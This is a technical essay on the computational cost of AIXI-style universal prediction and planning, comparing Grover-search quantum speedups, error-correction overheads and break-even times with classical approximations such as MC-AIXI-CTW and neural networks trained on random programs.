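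The construction of unpredictable generators also remains secure against quantum attackers, so if some function is one-way even for quantum computers, no fast quantum algorithm can perform universal extrapolation. Bennett and colleagues give black-box evidence that such functions exist. They prove that a quantum computer needs at least on the order of $2^{n/3}$ steps to reverse a random rearrangement of all $n$-bit strings, although applying it takes only one query.

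In 2024 Bruno Cavalar, Eli Goldin and colleagues proved a quantum version of this connection. It concerns *one-way puzzles*, which a quantum computer can generate together with their solutions but cannot solve efficiently without them. Such puzzles exist if and only if some quantum process generates strings whose probabilities are hard for a quantum computer to estimate. AIXI has to perform the same kind of task when it estimates the probability of a history to make predictions.

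The assumption that some functions are one-way for quantum computers is stronger than the assumption that NP lies outside BQP, because the first implies the second. It is also more relevant here, because it concerns typical cases. It rules out a fast predictor that succeeds whenever a short and fast program explains the data. It still allows for useful agents, since an agent can treat encrypted data as noise and predict everything else.

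### What would overturn this conclusion

A proof that BQP contains NP would make universal prediction much easier. A quantum computer would then need only polynomial time to find short, fast programs that fit the history. It could also estimate the total weight of these programs, because a randomised computer with an NP solver can approximately count the solutions to an NP problem. Bennett and colleagues proved that one polynomial-time quantum algorithm can use another as a subroutine and still run in polynomial time, so the whole calculation would take polynomial time. A proof that P = NP would have the same effect without a quantum computer, provided that the exponents in the running time were small enough to be practical.

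Planning over a few cycles with few actions would then also be feasible. Longer plans might remain hard, because PSPACE could still be larger than BQP. If BQP contained PP, the agent could also decide exactly which of two continuations has more weight. Long-horizon planning would be feasible in every case only if BQP equaled PSPACE.

The conjecture that NP lies outside BQP excludes only polynomial-time quantum algorithms for NP-complete problems, so it permits slower ones that are still much faster than Grover search. Some researchers therefore make a stronger assumption, the quantum strong exponential time hypothesis, under which no quantum algorithm can solve a standard NP-complete problem in substantially less than the square root of the time brute-force search takes.

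If an algorithm used the programs' code to reduce the search of $l$-bit programs from about $2^{l/2}$ rounds to $2^{l/3}$, 60-bit programs would take about a million rounds instead of 843 million, but 1,000-bit programs would still take about $2^{333}$. Searching programs of that length would require an algorithm that removes almost all of the exponential growth.

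## What the speedup is worth on a physical machine

At a billion steps a second, Grover's algorithm would search all 60-bit programs in about 20 days. A classical processor core reaches that speed, but quantum computers are much slower. Qubits are so error-prone that a long computation needs constant correction, and even in optimistic forecasts an error-corrected operation takes thousands of times as long as a classical one.

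### Why corrected operations are slow

Good physical qubits currently fail about once every 1,000 to 3,000 operations. The search of all 60-bit programs takes 843 million rounds of a million steps each, or about $8.4\times10^{14}$ steps in a row, and one uncorrected error can ruin the result.

Engineers therefore store each *logical qubit* in many physical qubits. The surface code, the leading scheme, arranges the physical qubits in a grid and repeatedly compares neighbouring ones. The comparisons reveal errors without revealing the stored information, and a classical computer uses them to work out what went wrong. The *code distance* $d$ is the smallest number of physical errors that can change a logical qubit unnoticed. If physical operations fail with probability $p$, Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, estimate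 the probability of a logical error as

$$p_L=0.03\left(\frac{p}{0.01}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

With $p=0.001$, raising the distance by two makes logical errors ten times rarer. In the running example, a history tape for reversible computing needs at least a million logical qubits, so there are about $10^{21}$ opportunities for a logical error. By the formula, a 99% chance of finishing without one requires a distance of 43. A logical qubit takes up about $2d^2$ physical qubits, or 3,700 at this distance, so the computer would need almost four billion. Bennett's memory-saving method might need only 15,000 logical qubits, or about 55 million physical ones, but it would take 58 times as long.

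Error correction also takes time. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one round of comparisons will take about a microsecond on superconducting hardware, and a logical operation needs many rounds. The most important operation for running ordinary programs is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The surface code cannot perform it directly, so a separate block of qubits, called a factory, must prepare a special state for each gate. This takes $5.5\,d$ rounds, or about 170 microseconds at a distance of 30. A classical chip performs a comparable operation in less than a nanosecond with a few transistors. The time multiplied by the amount of hardware is about ten billion times larger for the quantum gate.

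### A search that has to run without a break

A classical search can stop at any time, record which programs it has tried, and continue later. Grover's algorithm cannot record its progress, which consists of small changes in amplitudes that a measurement would destroy, so the computer has to keep correcting errors until the last round.

If a logical step takes 10 microseconds, the search over 60-bit programs takes about 270 years. This estimate favours the quantum computer because it counts only one run of the programs per round, although a real round also runs them backwards. If the computer stopped after a tenth of the rounds, it would find the match only 2.4% of the time. It would need 41 attempts on average, which together take four times as long as one complete search. Dividing the search into one-day attempts would increase the total time from 270 years to about ten million years.

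Measuring after about three quarters of the rounds, and starting again if necessary, reduces the average number of rounds by 12%, according to a result of Boyer and colleagues cited in *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues, 2019). But if the first attempt fails, two attempts take longer than one complete search. Jaques and colleagues show that when time is limited, one long run is more likely to succeed than several short ones.

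### What existing machines can do

In October 2026 Quantinuum, which builds computers from trapped ions (electrically charged atoms), announced a record for storing a logical qubit. According to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, its 98-qubit Helios machine had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's superconducting Willow chip in similar tests. The result comes from a preprint and concerns only memory. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports an error rate of about seven in 100,000 for a simple operation between two logical qubits.

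Quantinuum (2026) used up to 37 physical qubits per logical qubit and found that each increase in code distance made errors about twelve times rarer. The company expects to offer a larger fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, by 2029. The Vanguard USA mentions a company projection that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. The running example needs an error rate about a hundred billion times lower. If every further increase in distance brought the same improvement, reaching that rate would take about 1,300 physical qubits per logical qubit, but this extrapolates far beyond any experiment.

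Researchers have also run computations on encoded qubits. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, another type of gate that takes many resources to protect from errors. The computer produced random samples that are hard to generate on a classical computer. IBM reports that encoding reduced the effective error rate tenfold.

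Grover search has run only on a very small scale. In *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025), a version on physical qubits found a solution 76% of the time and did better than the version on logical qubits. Encoding logical qubits adds operations, and at current error rates these can cause more errors than the error-correcting code removes.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts broad practical benefits from machines that can perform between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ quantum operations. The running example needs more than 800 times $10^{12}$ operations, even if each program step takes only one.

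Trapped ions hold the accuracy record, but Babbush and colleagues estimate that they would be about a hundred times slower than superconducting qubits, taking 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate. They note that trapped ions may allow more efficient codes, which could make up for part of the difference in speed.

### Early estimates of the break-even point

A quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup always wins eventually, but the problem may have to be enormous. Babbush and colleagues calculate how long both computers would run at the point where they take equal time. If a quantum query takes $t_Q$, a classical one takes $t_C$, and $M$ quantum queries replace $M^c$ classical ones, the break-even time is

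$$T^*=t_Q\left(\frac{t_Q}{t_C}\right)^{1/(c-1)}$$

For a quadratic speedup, $c=2$ and the break-even time is $t_Q^2/t_C$. The table shows the paper's results for two cases. The first is a query of 100 Toffoli gates, which is simpler than almost any useful query. The second is simulated annealing, a method that searches for good solutions by making random changes, applied to a problem with 512 variables.

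| Case | Speedup | One classical core | Classical search a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Toffoli gates | Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 280 years |
| Simulated annealing | Quadratic | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Simulated annealing | Quartic ($c=4$) | 2.9 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The quartic figures are hypothetical, because simulated annealing is not known to allow such a speedup. Babbush and colleagues conclude that early error-corrected machines will need speedups well beyond quadratic. They also calculate that making Toffoli gates ten times faster would not change this conclusion.

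*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) makes more generous assumptions. Its future quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per logical operation and can operate on all qubits at once. The paper compares it with a single classical chip that has as many transistors as a graphics processor from 2020. For a quadratic speedup to make the quantum computer faster than the chip within two weeks, a query could contain at most 68 operations on single bits, whereas a query in the running example takes a million steps. The limit of 68 may itself be too high, because it follows from a quantum speed of 2.35 million operations a second. The paper's table of speeds gives 235,000, which would reduce the limit to less than one operation.

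### What later estimates changed

Omanakuttan, He and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*. They look for values that satisfy every condition in a random logical formula, where each condition involves eight variables. In their design, many factories make special states in parallel, so the computer rarely waits for them. Their decoders also use about a hundredth of the computing power assumed in an earlier study.

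With a quartic speedup, the quantum computer matches the classical computer after 15 hours, using 74 million physical qubits. With a quadratic speedup, it needs three years and 152 million qubits. These figures assume that the classical computer can use only as much energy as the quantum computer uses for decoding, which in the quartic case is enough to run only 46 processor cores. The quartic speedup is extrapolated from smaller circuits, and the estimate omits the time needed to move qubits.

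*Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure* (Brehm and Weggemans, 2024) examines similar formulas with added patterns like those in industrial problems. Classical solvers exploit these patterns, and almost all quantum speedups disappear. With a one-day limit for finding a solution, only Grover's algorithm might beat the classical solver, and only in a narrow range of cases.

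Incudini and Mazzola compare two quantum methods for sampling likely states of a system of interacting magnetic spins, assuming the same hypothetical hardware for both. A quantum version of the best classical method, with a quadratic speedup, breaks even after about a thousand years. Their own method, which uses quantum dynamics to propose new states, breaks even in less than a day. But they simulated only three to ten spins and extrapolated the speedup to larger systems.

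Better engineering has made moderate speedups look more useful, but a quantum computer would still have to run for years before a quadratic speedup let it overtake a classical one. The larger speedups rely on features of particular problems, and AIXI's arbitrary programs are not known to have those features.

### Breaking even in the running example

Suppose the classical computer performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. The largest supercomputers perform about that many arithmetic operations. By the figures of Hoefler and colleagues, thirteen specialised chips could also reach this speed if each program step were a single operation on bits. With 10 microseconds per quantum step and a million steps per program, the search times are:

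| Program length | Classical search | Grover search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 seconds | 95 days |
| 60 bits | 13 days | 270 years |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | 270,000 years |
| 86 bits | 2.5 million years | 2.2 million years |
| 100 bits | 40 billion years | 280 million years |

Near 86 bits, the two methods take the same time, about two million years. Counting the backward run in each round would move this point to 88 bits and eight million years.

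Amplitude estimation has the same problem. To estimate the probability of a history with 40 bits of information to within 10%, the quantum computer needs at least 22 years, while the classical computer can draw enough random samples in two minutes.

For Grover search, the break-even time is

$$T^*=\left(\frac{\pi}{4}\right)^2 t\,\tau^2 v$$

where $t$ is the number of steps each program runs, $\tau$ is the time per quantum step, and $v$ is the number of classical steps per second. The next table keeps the classical speed at $10^{18}$ and varies the quantum speed.

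| Time per quantum step | Basis | Search of 60-bit programs | Break-even length | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | Babbush and colleagues, trapped ions | 450,000 years | 107 bits | 6 trillion years |
| 170 microseconds | Babbush and colleagues, superconducting | 4,500 years | 94 bits | 570 million years |
| 30 microseconds | Omanakuttan and colleagues, main estimate | 800 years | 89 bits | 18 million years |
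| 6 microseconds | Omanakuttan and colleagues, possible improvement | 160 years | 84 bits | 700,000 years |

The duration of a quantum step matters most, because the break-even time is proportional to its square. Making quantum steps ten times faster divides the break-even time by 100, while making the classical computer ten times slower divides it by only ten. Speed also has a larger effect than accuracy in the study by Omanakuttan and colleagues. The break-even time against a supercomputer with 725,760 cores falls from 65 hours to 7 if the logical cycle is five times faster, and to 25 if the physical error rate is ten times lower.

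The running example would break even within a year only if each logical step took about 7 nanoseconds or less. Incudini and Mazzola consider 20 nanoseconds optimistic for a single physical operation, before error correction. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, considers it unlikely that quantum hardware will ever perform elementary operations faster than classical hardware, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

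The break-even point also depends on the classical computer used for comparison. Against a single core performing a billion steps a second, Grover search breaks even at 26 bits, after 17 hours. About 500 such cores would delay that to a year, and AIXI's programs are easy to divide among cores because each one runs independently.

With a quartic speedup, the running example would break even in about two and a half days. Finding such a speedup would help far more than any plausible improvement in hardware.

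### Adding more machines

Dividing the programs among $k$ classical computers makes the search $k$ times faster. Dividing them among $k$ quantum computers makes it only $\sqrt k$ times faster, because each computer still needs about $\sqrt{N/k}$ rounds to search its $N/k$ programs. A hundred quantum computers are therefore ten times as fast as one, and Zalka proved that no other arrangement is substantially faster. A scheme in *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) slightly improves on an established method of parallel Grover search, but the gain becomes negligible for large searches.

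In the running example, one classical machine finishes the search in 13 days. Quantum computers would match that time only if 53 million of them worked together. That many classical machines would finish in about a fiftieth of a second.

Adding more machines of both kinds does not shorten the break-even time. With a million of each, the two methods break even at 106 bits instead of 86, but the search still takes two million years. Under the assumptions of the example, a quantum computer can be the better choice only for searches longer than that. Within a year, one classical machine can search all programs of 64 bits, but one quantum computer can search only all programs of 43 bits.

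### Lessons from attacks on AES

Cryptographers have studied the resources needed for Grover search in most detail for AES, the cipher from the earlier example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these resource estimates to define security levels for new encryption methods. Because Grover search needs one long computation, NIST also assumes a limit on how many operations an attacker can perform in sequence. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) gives three such limits, $2^{40}$, $2^{64}$ and $2^{96}$, which correspond to roughly a year, a decade and a millennium of computation on increasingly fast machines. The first limit allows 29 microseconds per operation, close to the estimates for superconducting hardware. According to Jaques and colleagues, the last is based on hypothetical atom-sized qubits that exchange signals at the speed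 of light.

An attacker who reaches the limit has to use more machines, each running for a shorter time. Running for $1/x$ of the time takes $x^2$ machines, so total operations rise by a factor of $x$. NIST estimated that finding a 128-bit AES key takes $2^{170}$ quantum gates divided by the limit, compared with $2^{143}$ gates for a classical search. Jaques and colleagues lowered the $2^{170}$ to about $2^{157}$ by designing faster circuits that use more qubits. A later comparison of 78 designs lowered it only to $2^{156.26}$, so most of the easy reductions may already have been found.

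If at most $2^{40}$ operations can run in sequence, the attack still takes about $2^{117}$ gates. Finishing in a year would require about $10^{23}$ gates operating at once. The attack uses fewer gates than a classical search, but each quantum gate requires far more resources than a classical one.

AIXI's search is harder in one respect, because a program takes much longer to run than a cipher. Searching all 60-bit programs under the same limit would take about 590,000 quantum computers, and searching all 128-bit programs would take about $10^{26}$.

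### Memory that a quantum computer can search

Some versions of AIXI must search a stored list, such as AIXItl's list of valid candidates. A quantum computer needs *quantum random-access memory* (QRAM) to read many entries in superposition.

An early design in *Architectures for a quantum random access memory* (2008) arranges switches in a tree. With $n$-bit addresses it needs on the order of $2^n$ switches, but each request activates only about $n$ of them. Requests are therefore fast, but the device has to be as large as the list. *Resilience of quantum random access memory to generic noise* (2020) gives similar scaling. A memory with $N$ entries handles a request in time of order $\log N$ and needs on the order of $N$ extra qubits.

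A list that marks which 60-bit candidates are valid has $2^{60}$ entries, so the memory would need about $10^{18}$ extra qubits, even before error correction. Without this memory, the quantum computer would have to read the whole list for every request. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that reading it once would take their quantum computer 37 years and a classical chip 32 hours.

Jaques and Rattew (2023) raise a more general objection in *QRAM*. If the memory needs outside control for every request, its owner could often use the control hardware to run a parallel classical algorithm that is just as fast. In the running example, $2^{60}$ simple processors could each run one program, and at a billion steps a second they would finish in a millisecond. A memory that works without outside control would avoid this objection, but Jaques and Rattew find that every proposal for one depends on doubtful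 physical assumptions.

For short lists, the memory is more realistic, but there is less to gain. Finding one entry among a million takes about 800 Grover rounds. If each request passes through 20 levels of switches at 10 microseconds per level, the search takes 0.16 seconds. A single classical core can check a million entries in a few milliseconds.

### The largest search the universe allows

Physics also limits how much computation is possible. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations on $10^{90}$ bits since it began. Since $10^{120}$ is about $2^{399}$, a classical search that used every operation to test one program could cover programs of up to 399 bits. An ideal Grover search with one operation per round could cover about 800 bits, or 100 characters of text. If each program runs for a million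 steps, the limits fall to about 379 bits for the classical search and 758 bits for the Grover search.

Even these figures overstate what Grover search could do, because the algorithm needs its operations in sequence and most of the universe's operations happen in parallel. If the $10^{90}$ bits formed $10^{87}$ quantum computers with 1,000 bits each, each computer could perform $10^{33}$ operations, enough for $10^{27}$ rounds of a million operations. Together they could search about $10^{87}\times(10^{27})^2=10^{141}$ programs, which is roughly the number of programs 468 bits long. The program that generates the AES keystream in the earlier example is 5,256 bits long.

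## How classical approximations save more by giving up generality

Even a computer the size of the universe could not search programs much longer than a line of text. Researchers who want an agent they can run therefore replace arbitrary programs with a simpler set of hypotheses. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes one such agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, which ran on an ordinary workstation. It makes predictions by averaging over prediction trees, and it plans by sampling possible futures.

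### Averaging over prediction trees

A prediction tree gives the probability of the next bit, based on the most recent ones. The simplest tree uses no earlier bits. Another splits on the last bit, giving one probability after a 0 and another after a 1. Each branch can split again on the bit before, down to a maximum depth $D$. With $D=2$ there are five trees: one without splits, one that splits once, and three that split again after a 0, after a 1, or after both.

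Each leaf predicts the next bit by counting the bits that have followed its context so far. If these are $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it assigns probability $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$ to the next bit being 1. A new leaf therefore assigns two 0s in a row the probability $\frac12\cdot\frac34=\frac38$. As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses have more weight. For $D=2$, the tree without splits has weight 1/2 and the other four trees have weight 1/8 each.

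Suppose the record starts with 01, and the next four bits are 0101. The tree without splits gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. In the other trees, one side has received only 0s and the other only 1s, so each gives them $\frac38\cdot\frac38=\frac9{64}$. The weighted average is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac3{128}+4\cdot\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac9{64}=\tfrac{21}{256}$$

*Context tree weighting* (CTW) computes this average without listing the trees. It keeps one pair of counts for every context and works upwards from the longest contexts with the rule

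$$P_n=\tfrac12\,K_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $K_n$ is the probability of the bits that followed context $n$ if the tree stops there. $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the averages for the two contexts that are one bit longer. At the maximum depth, $P_n=K_n$. In the example, both one-bit contexts have $P=\frac38$, so the total is $\frac12\cdot\frac3{128}+\frac12\cdot\frac38\cdot\frac38$, which is 21/256 again.

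The product works because the two sides of a split are independent. With $D=3$, each side can be any of the five smaller trees, which makes 25 combinations. One multiplication of the two sums covers all 25, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ covers four products.

A new bit changes only the $D+1$ contexts that came before it. To predict the next bit in the example, the computer adds a 0 to three contexts and gets a new total of 33/512. Dividing this by the old total, 21/256, gives a 79% probability that the pattern continues.

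There are $N_D=N_{D-1}^2+1$ trees of depth up to $D$, counting the tree without splits, so the square root of $N_D$ is almost exactly $N_{D-1}$. A quantum computer with a quadratic speedup could therefore look back only one bit further than a classical computer that went through the trees one by one.

| Depth $D$ | Trees | Square root | Contexts that CTW updates per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.2 | 3 |
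| 3 | 26 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 458,330 | 677 | 6 |
| 8 | $1.9\times10^{45}$ | $4.4\times10^{22}$ | 9 |
| 32 | a number with 760 million digits | a number with 380 million digits | 33 |

CTW also computes the average exactly, while amplitude estimation would only approximate it. Because the counts carry over from one cycle to the next, the agent never has to reprocess its history.

Veness and colleagues turn CTW into a model of an environment by writing each percept as a series of bits and using a separate set of trees for each bit. The trees can use the agent's actions as context but don't predict them. With the running example's 4-bit percepts and $D=32$, the agent updates 138 contexts per cycle.

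### Sampling the future

For planning, the agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds only a small part of the expectimax tree. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the present, follow the part of the tree already in memory. Choose actions by the rule below and draw each percept at random from the model's predictions.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
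3. Continue to the horizon with random actions.
4. Use the total reward to update the average at every point along the path.

The rule has to try promising actions often without neglecting the others. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat V_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

where $\hat V_a$ is the action's average reward so far, $T_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $T$ is the number of visits to this point, and $C$ is a constant. Suppose $C=1$, one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials, and another has averaged 0.5 over ten. The scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next.

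In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man, the agent had four actions, 65,536 possible observations and a horizon of four cycles. That makes about $5\times10^{21}$ possible futures, not counting rewards. During learning, the agent simulated 500 of them before each action it planned.

### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight smaller problems, and it came close to optimal play in all of them. The table shows the resources it needed for four.

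| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each first action many times and follows it with random actions. This made a large difference only in an extended tiger problem, where the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. There the average reward per cycle fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They suggest that in most of their problems, an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. If so, a faster planner would have helped little.

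In Pac-Man the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever was in its line of sight, and could smell food a few squares away. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Its trees used 96 bits of context and each cycle took 26, so it remembered less than four cycles. This short memory and the short horizon may explain the erratic moves.

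### What the approximation gives up

Prediction trees cover far fewer environments than programs do. Suppose an environment produces random blocks of 100 bits and repeats each block once. A short program can describe this rule, and AIXI would soon predict every second block perfectly. To predict a repeated bit, a tree has to look back 100 bits to the matching one, which a tree of depth 32 cannot do. A tree of depth 100 can, but it also has to split on all the bits in between, and its predictions must be learned separately at each of its $2^{100}$ leaves. Veness and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

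Theoretical guarantees still hold in environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, by a rule that doesn't change. If the trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles. The tree search converges to the correct values as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but we can infer little from this about its accuracy after 500 simulations. In an experiment in *AIXIjs*, even an agent that knew the true rules of a small grid world never found the reward when it drew too few samples.

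MC-AIXI-CTW also has to take random actions sometimes to explore. AIXI would explore whenever the expected benefit was large enough, but calculating that benefit requires a much longer planning horizon than MC-AIXI-CTW can feasibly compute.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

The hard part of universal prediction is finding the programs that fit a particular history. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) avoid this search by training neural networks to predict the output of random programs, which are easy to run. The networks' average loss is lowest when their predictions equal those of the weighted mixture of all the programs. With unlimited data and a large enough network, perfect training would therefore produce a version of Solomonoff's predictor with limits on program length and running time.

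The programs used a simple universal language with seven instructions. Each ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes. The types included transformers, which large language models use, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. They trained each network on 64 million sequences.

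In a separate experiment, they trained networks on sequences from random prediction trees, for which CTW is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. This shows that a network can learn to average over a very large set of hypotheses, at least when an efficient method for doing so exists.

Nobody can compute the best possible predictions for the output of random programs. The networks did better than a loose estimate based on program length, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

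The amount of data is one reason for caution. A history with 40 bits of information turns up about once in a trillion random programs, so 64 million sequences probably don't include it. The network would then have to generalise from other sequences, and for some histories no fast method can succeed. A network makes each prediction with a fixed amount of computation, so it is no more likely than other fast methods to predict the AES keystream.

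*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes a language model as one specific Turing machine rather than a universal machine that can run any program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's stricter conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's method.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much accuracy a predictor can lose through imperfect training. If its average loss over whole sequences is $\eta$ bits above the minimum, then its total squared error, averaged over all environments by prior weight, is at most $0.69\,\eta$ higher than the ideal predictor's. But in a single environment whose shortest program has $K$ bits, the extra error can be on the order of $\eta\cdot2^K$.

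Their proof modifies a good predictor so that it fails after one rare history. If the history has probability $q$, replacing the next $N$ predictions with coin flips raises the average loss by at most $qN$ bits. For a 40-bit history and $\eta=0.001$, the predictor could flip coins for the next 1.1 billion bits. No realistic test of average performance would reveal this. Amplitude estimation gives an error bound for the particular history the agent has observed, which is part of the reason it needs 70 million evaluations.

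Li and Teng show that designers can limit the error on an important group of environments by including more of them in the training data. If the group makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, the extra error averaged over the group is on the order of $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare the group was originally. But the designers have to know in advance which environments will matter.

### Quantum speedups inside an approximation

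A square-root speedup does little for a search that would take longer than the age of the universe. It could matter more in a method that already works, depending on how much of that method consists of sampling or unstructured search.

Context tree weighting contains neither. Updating 33 contexts already takes little computation, and a quantum computer would do the same arithmetic more slowly. Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, and each update depends on the one before. Once trained, the network makes predictions without any search.

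Generating the training data involves sampling random programs, many of which print nothing interesting. Amplitude amplification could find interesting ones in fewer runs. However, Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold just by choosing instructions with unequal probabilities, and they prove that this can preserve universality. Amplification would save as many runs only if fewer than about one program in 19,000 were interesting to begin with.

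Monte Carlo tree search is a better candidate, since it spends most of its time averaging random samples. *Quantum Monte Carlo Tree Search with Fixed Confidence* (Hu, Hu and Zhou, 2026) studies a two-player game tree with uncertain values at its leaves. Quantum estimation gives the usual quadratic saving at each leaf. In each round, the algorithm estimates all remaining leaves, removes clearly worse moves, and doubles the precision for the next round.

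The rounds are necessary because a quantum computer has to finish an estimate before it can read anything, and the quantum algorithm starts each estimate afresh. A classical search can adjust after every sample and reuse earlier ones. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that uses classical sampling for rough estimates and switches to quantum estimation when that takes fewer queries. Chance enters their tree only at the leaves, whereas AIXI's percepts are uncertain in every cycle.

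They also count queries rather than time, and in MC-AIXI-CTW a query would be a whole simulated future. In the tiger problem, one simulation updates about 4,500 contexts. If each update takes 1,000 logical operations of 10 microseconds each, running the simulation forwards and backwards takes about 90 seconds. Choosing an action would then take about four hours with 158 simulations, the square root of 25,000, compared with 10.6 seconds for all 25,000 on a classical computer. The quantum computer would also need to read the stored counts in superposition, for what could be more than 20 million contexts.

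Belief updates can also rely on sampling. Cunha and colleagues speed up one classical planner, but they note that other classical planners can be more efficient and leave open whether those would benefit too.

A quantum computer might be most useful for models that are richer than prediction trees but much simpler than arbitrary programs. Veness and colleagues mention three larger classes of trees for which prediction takes time exponential in the depth $D$. If such a class has no shortcut, and the task is to find one good model among $2^D$, Grover search could handle twice the depth with the same number of evaluations. With 1,000 steps per evaluation and 10 microseconds per quantum step, Grover search would overtake a single classical core after about four minutes and a thousand cores after about three days. But 1,000 steps are only enough to test a model on a short history, and longer tests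 would delay the break-even point.
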